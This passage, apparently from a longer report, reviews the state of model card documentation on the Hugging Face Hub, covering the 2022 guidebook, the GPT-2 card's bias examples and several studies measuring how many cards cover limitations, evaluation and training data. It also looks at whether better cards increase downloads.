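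Missing metadata can cause developers practical problems. For example, the Hub once assumed that many models worked with Transformers, Hugging Face's software library, but developers of models added since August 2024 have had to state this themselves. Leaving out a model's limitations has no comparable effect, so developers have less immediate reason to write about them.

### The 2022 guidebook

Ezi Ozoani, Marissa Gerchick and Margaret Mitchell wrote Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook* in 2022. Mitchell had been first author on the original model card proposal. They hoped a single document could serve developers, students, policymakers and people affected by a model, but recognised that this was difficult. They released the guidebook with an updated template, an annotated copy that explains how to fill it in, and a tool for writing a card without programming.

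The team studied existing cards and grouped the most common headings, mainly those in the 200 most downloaded models. It also drafted cards for several dozen models and submitted them as pull requests, proposed changes that others can discuss before the owner accepts them. According to Hugging Face's *The Landscape of ML Documentation Tools*, a chapter of the guidebook, the Hub already had 101,041 models, so the team could write cards for only a tiny fraction.

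The guidance divides the work of writing a card among developers, experts on social effects and project managers. Few people who publish on the Hub have such a team. Chakraborti and colleagues examined 456,545 ready-to-use models in June 2024 and found that individuals had contributed about 88% of them. An earlier user study by Hugging Face found that the sections on uses and limitations were the hardest to write.

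Hugging Face has also taken part in government consultations. Solaiman's Hugging Face profile lists a March 2023 newsletter on "ethical openness" and the company's June 2023 response to a US agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, on AI accountability. In 2025 the company commented on drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and on a US project to draft AI standards. In February 2026 it responded to a US request for information about the security of AI agents. Hugging Face says it uses this policy work to share what it has learned from its research, transparency mechanisms and platform safeguards.

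### The GPT-2 page

Hugging Face's staff wrote a new model card for the platform's page on the smallest version of GPT-2, to complete the information OpenAI had provided and to give specific examples of bias. They quoted OpenAI's warnings about false statements and bias, then had the model complete two sentences five times each.

The model's completions of "The White man worked as a" included a plumber, a journalist and a bus conductor. Its completions of "The Black man worked as a" included a car salesman and a police sergeant, but also a slave and "a man-eating monster". Ten completions are too few to measure how often the model produces such text, but they give concrete examples of the problem and come from a version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had left out of its bias comparison.

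The staff published their code and fixed the random seed, which controls the program's random choices, so that others could repeat the test. They also warned that the bias would affect every fine-tuned version of the model. The warning is a sensible precaution, but the ten completions cannot show that the bias carries over to every fine-tuned version.

The page also includes test scores. The smallest GPT-2 predicted the last word correctly in 45.99% of the LAMBADA passages, compared with 63.24% for the largest. A platform can test a model it hosts, but it depends on the developer for facts such as how long training took. Hugging Face staff noted that OpenAI had not disclosed this.

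### How many models have a card

Two early studies found that most models on the Hub had no documentation. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) found that in July 2022, 39.62% of the Hub's 55,280 models had a card that wasn't empty, and 28.48% of its 6,758 datasets were documented. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found a similar share for models in October 2022. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covered more models and found a much higher share.

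| Study | Date of count | Models | Share with a card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oreamuno and colleagues | July 2022 | 55,280 | 40% |
| Liang and colleagues | October 2022 | 74,970 | 43% |
| Laufer and colleagues | 2025 | 1.86 million | 67% |

In Liang and colleagues' study, models with cards received 90.5% of all downloads. Someone who chose a popular model in 2022 would therefore usually have found a card, even though most models had none.

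The later increase may not mean that more developers were writing careful documentation. Half of the cards Laufer and colleagues collected had fewer than about 240 words, and the shortest had 11 characters. About 30% of models adapted from other models had cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated".

Cards for adapted models were also about half as long as those of the models they came from. Some of the difference may be harmless, since a developer can refer readers to the original card instead of repeating it. But fine-tuning can change how a model behaves, as the Middlebury researchers showed when they trained GPT-2 on extremist writing, so the original model's test results may no longer apply.

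### What the cards contain

Liang and colleagues searched all 32,111 cards for keywords associated with each standard section. Most had something about training, but few covered limitations or evaluation. The cards for the 100 most downloaded models were more complete.

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
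| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Software had apparently written about 85% of the environmental sections. The evaluation sections tended to report overall scores rather than the results by group that Mitchell and colleagues had wanted. Only 8.1% of the completed sections on uses discussed misuse or out-of-scope uses.

Counting sections can make documentation look better than it is, because a heading may have nothing under it. Oreamuno and colleagues read a random sample of 378 cards by hand. About half had a heading for intended use, but in 31% of the sample that heading was empty. Only one card (0.3%) had a section on ethical considerations.

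Some software also fills new cards with placeholder text such as "More information needed", which Chakraborti and colleagues removed before counting. Of the 456,545 models they examined, 15.9% had evaluation information and 2.2% had information about risks and limitations. Liang and colleagues' figure for limitations is equivalent to about 7% of all models. The two samples differ, but Chakraborti and colleagues also found a much lower rate than Liang and colleagues did among models with cards.

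None of these studies checked whether the cards were accurate. If a developer wrote that a model had no known biases without testing for any, a count of completed sections could still include it. Checking the claim would require running the model, which is far more work than scanning the text.

More recent studies have also found gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) assessed 100 cards from the Hub and found evaluation metrics in more than 90%, but out-of-scope uses in only about 60%. These rates are much higher than those from 2022, though 100 cards are a small sample from a site with around two million models.

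*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) covers 97,940 models. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of a system's components and their origins. The researchers generated one for each model from its repository, and the average completeness score was 54 out of 100. Models with better cards scored higher overall, partly because the card counts towards the score.

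### Training data

According to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), developers identified the training data in the metadata of only 7.1% of 1.9 million models on the Hub. Some of the others may describe their data in the text of the card, but users cannot use the dataset filter to find those models.

Solaiman co-authored *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which looked at downloads instead of counting every model equally. The team hired annotators to record details that the Hub's metadata often lacked. They found that models with disclosed and available training data received 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025. Unlike the count of cards, this measure got worse. The fall could reflect a change in which models people chose as well as greater secrecy among developers.

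### High performers and large developers

Model cards that report an evaluation are more likely to document risks, although a good test score does not guarantee it. In a smaller group of 7,092 models with known sizes and public training data, Chakraborti and colleagues found that the odds of risk documentation were about 2.5 times as high when the card also reported an evaluation, after adjusting for factors such as model size and team size. (Their abstract gives the number of models as 7,902, but their methods and results use 7,092.)

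The pattern was different for the 789 models in this group that had competed on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked language models by their average score on six tests. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 53% lower odds of risk documentation. The average chance of risk documentation in this group was 8.7%, and 53% lower odds would reduce that to about 4%.

Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that competition for high scores can draw attention away from safety. That is plausible, but the study cannot show that the leaderboard caused the difference. Only about 69 of the 789 models had any risks documented, which is few for an analysis with 24 variables.

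Large developers also leave out a great deal. Reuel and colleagues studied 186 release reports and, for each kind of social impact, counted how many had no evaluation of it.

| Topic | Reports with no evaluation |
|---|---|
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 92% |
| Privacy | 83% |
| Bias | 67% |
| Unequal performance between groups | 65% |
| Environmental costs | 59% |
| Financial costs | 54% |
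| Sensitive content | 50% |

The ten interviews suggest some reasons. One developer said that bias was not a priority and that the company played it down because of the political climate. Another said that companies avoided reporting environmental costs because they did not want to look bad. For privacy and working conditions, the researchers also blamed a lack of reliable methods.

Reuel and colleagues scored the detail of each evaluation from 0 to 3. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. This gap is probably exaggerated, because a developer's report received a zero for every topic it omitted, whereas the researchers found third-party studies by searching for evaluations of each topic.

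Hugging Face scored poorly as a developer. The reports for its own five models averaged 0.43, below OpenAI's 0.74 and Google's 1.30, and did not cover privacy, unequal performance or working conditions. Several of the study's authors, including a lead author, work at Hugging Face. They scored its models by the same procedure as everyone else's.

### Whether better cards increase downloads

Developers might write more documentation if it attracted users. Liang and colleagues tested whether it does by adding cards to 42 fairly popular models that had no card or a card of 100 words or fewer. A Hugging Face employee wrote the new cards, which averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The researchers compared downloads in the three weeks before and after the change, with 92 similar models that didn't get new cards as a control group.

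They added the cards in two batches, a week apart. In the first batch of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, almost the same as the 2.4% rise in the control group. In the second batch of 16, they rose by 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 48%, while the control group showed no significant change.

Liang and colleagues suggested that the Thanksgiving holiday might have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak because the three weeks after the second batch also included Thanksgiving. There were so few models that a surge of interest in one or two could have shifted the average a lot. The experiment is some evidence that cards can help, but it needs to be repeated with more models.

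Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, studied a much larger sample of 66,909 models. They compared the most popular 10% with the least popular 80%, by downloads and by likes. On both measures, popular models had longer cards with more code examples and more links to papers and software. However, a well-known developer may have both a large audience and more time to write. Wu and colleagues also excluded models with fewer than two likes, which removed 93% of the models that had passed their earlier filters, so their results may not apply to obscure models.

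Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people read a card. Longpre and colleagues found that old software kept downloading some early models automatically, without anyone making real use of them. The page for the smallest GPT-2 showed about 10 million downloads in a month, some of which may have come from such software. A person can also read a card and rightly decide that the model is unsuitable. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, that decision would have counted only as a missing download, even though the card had been useful.
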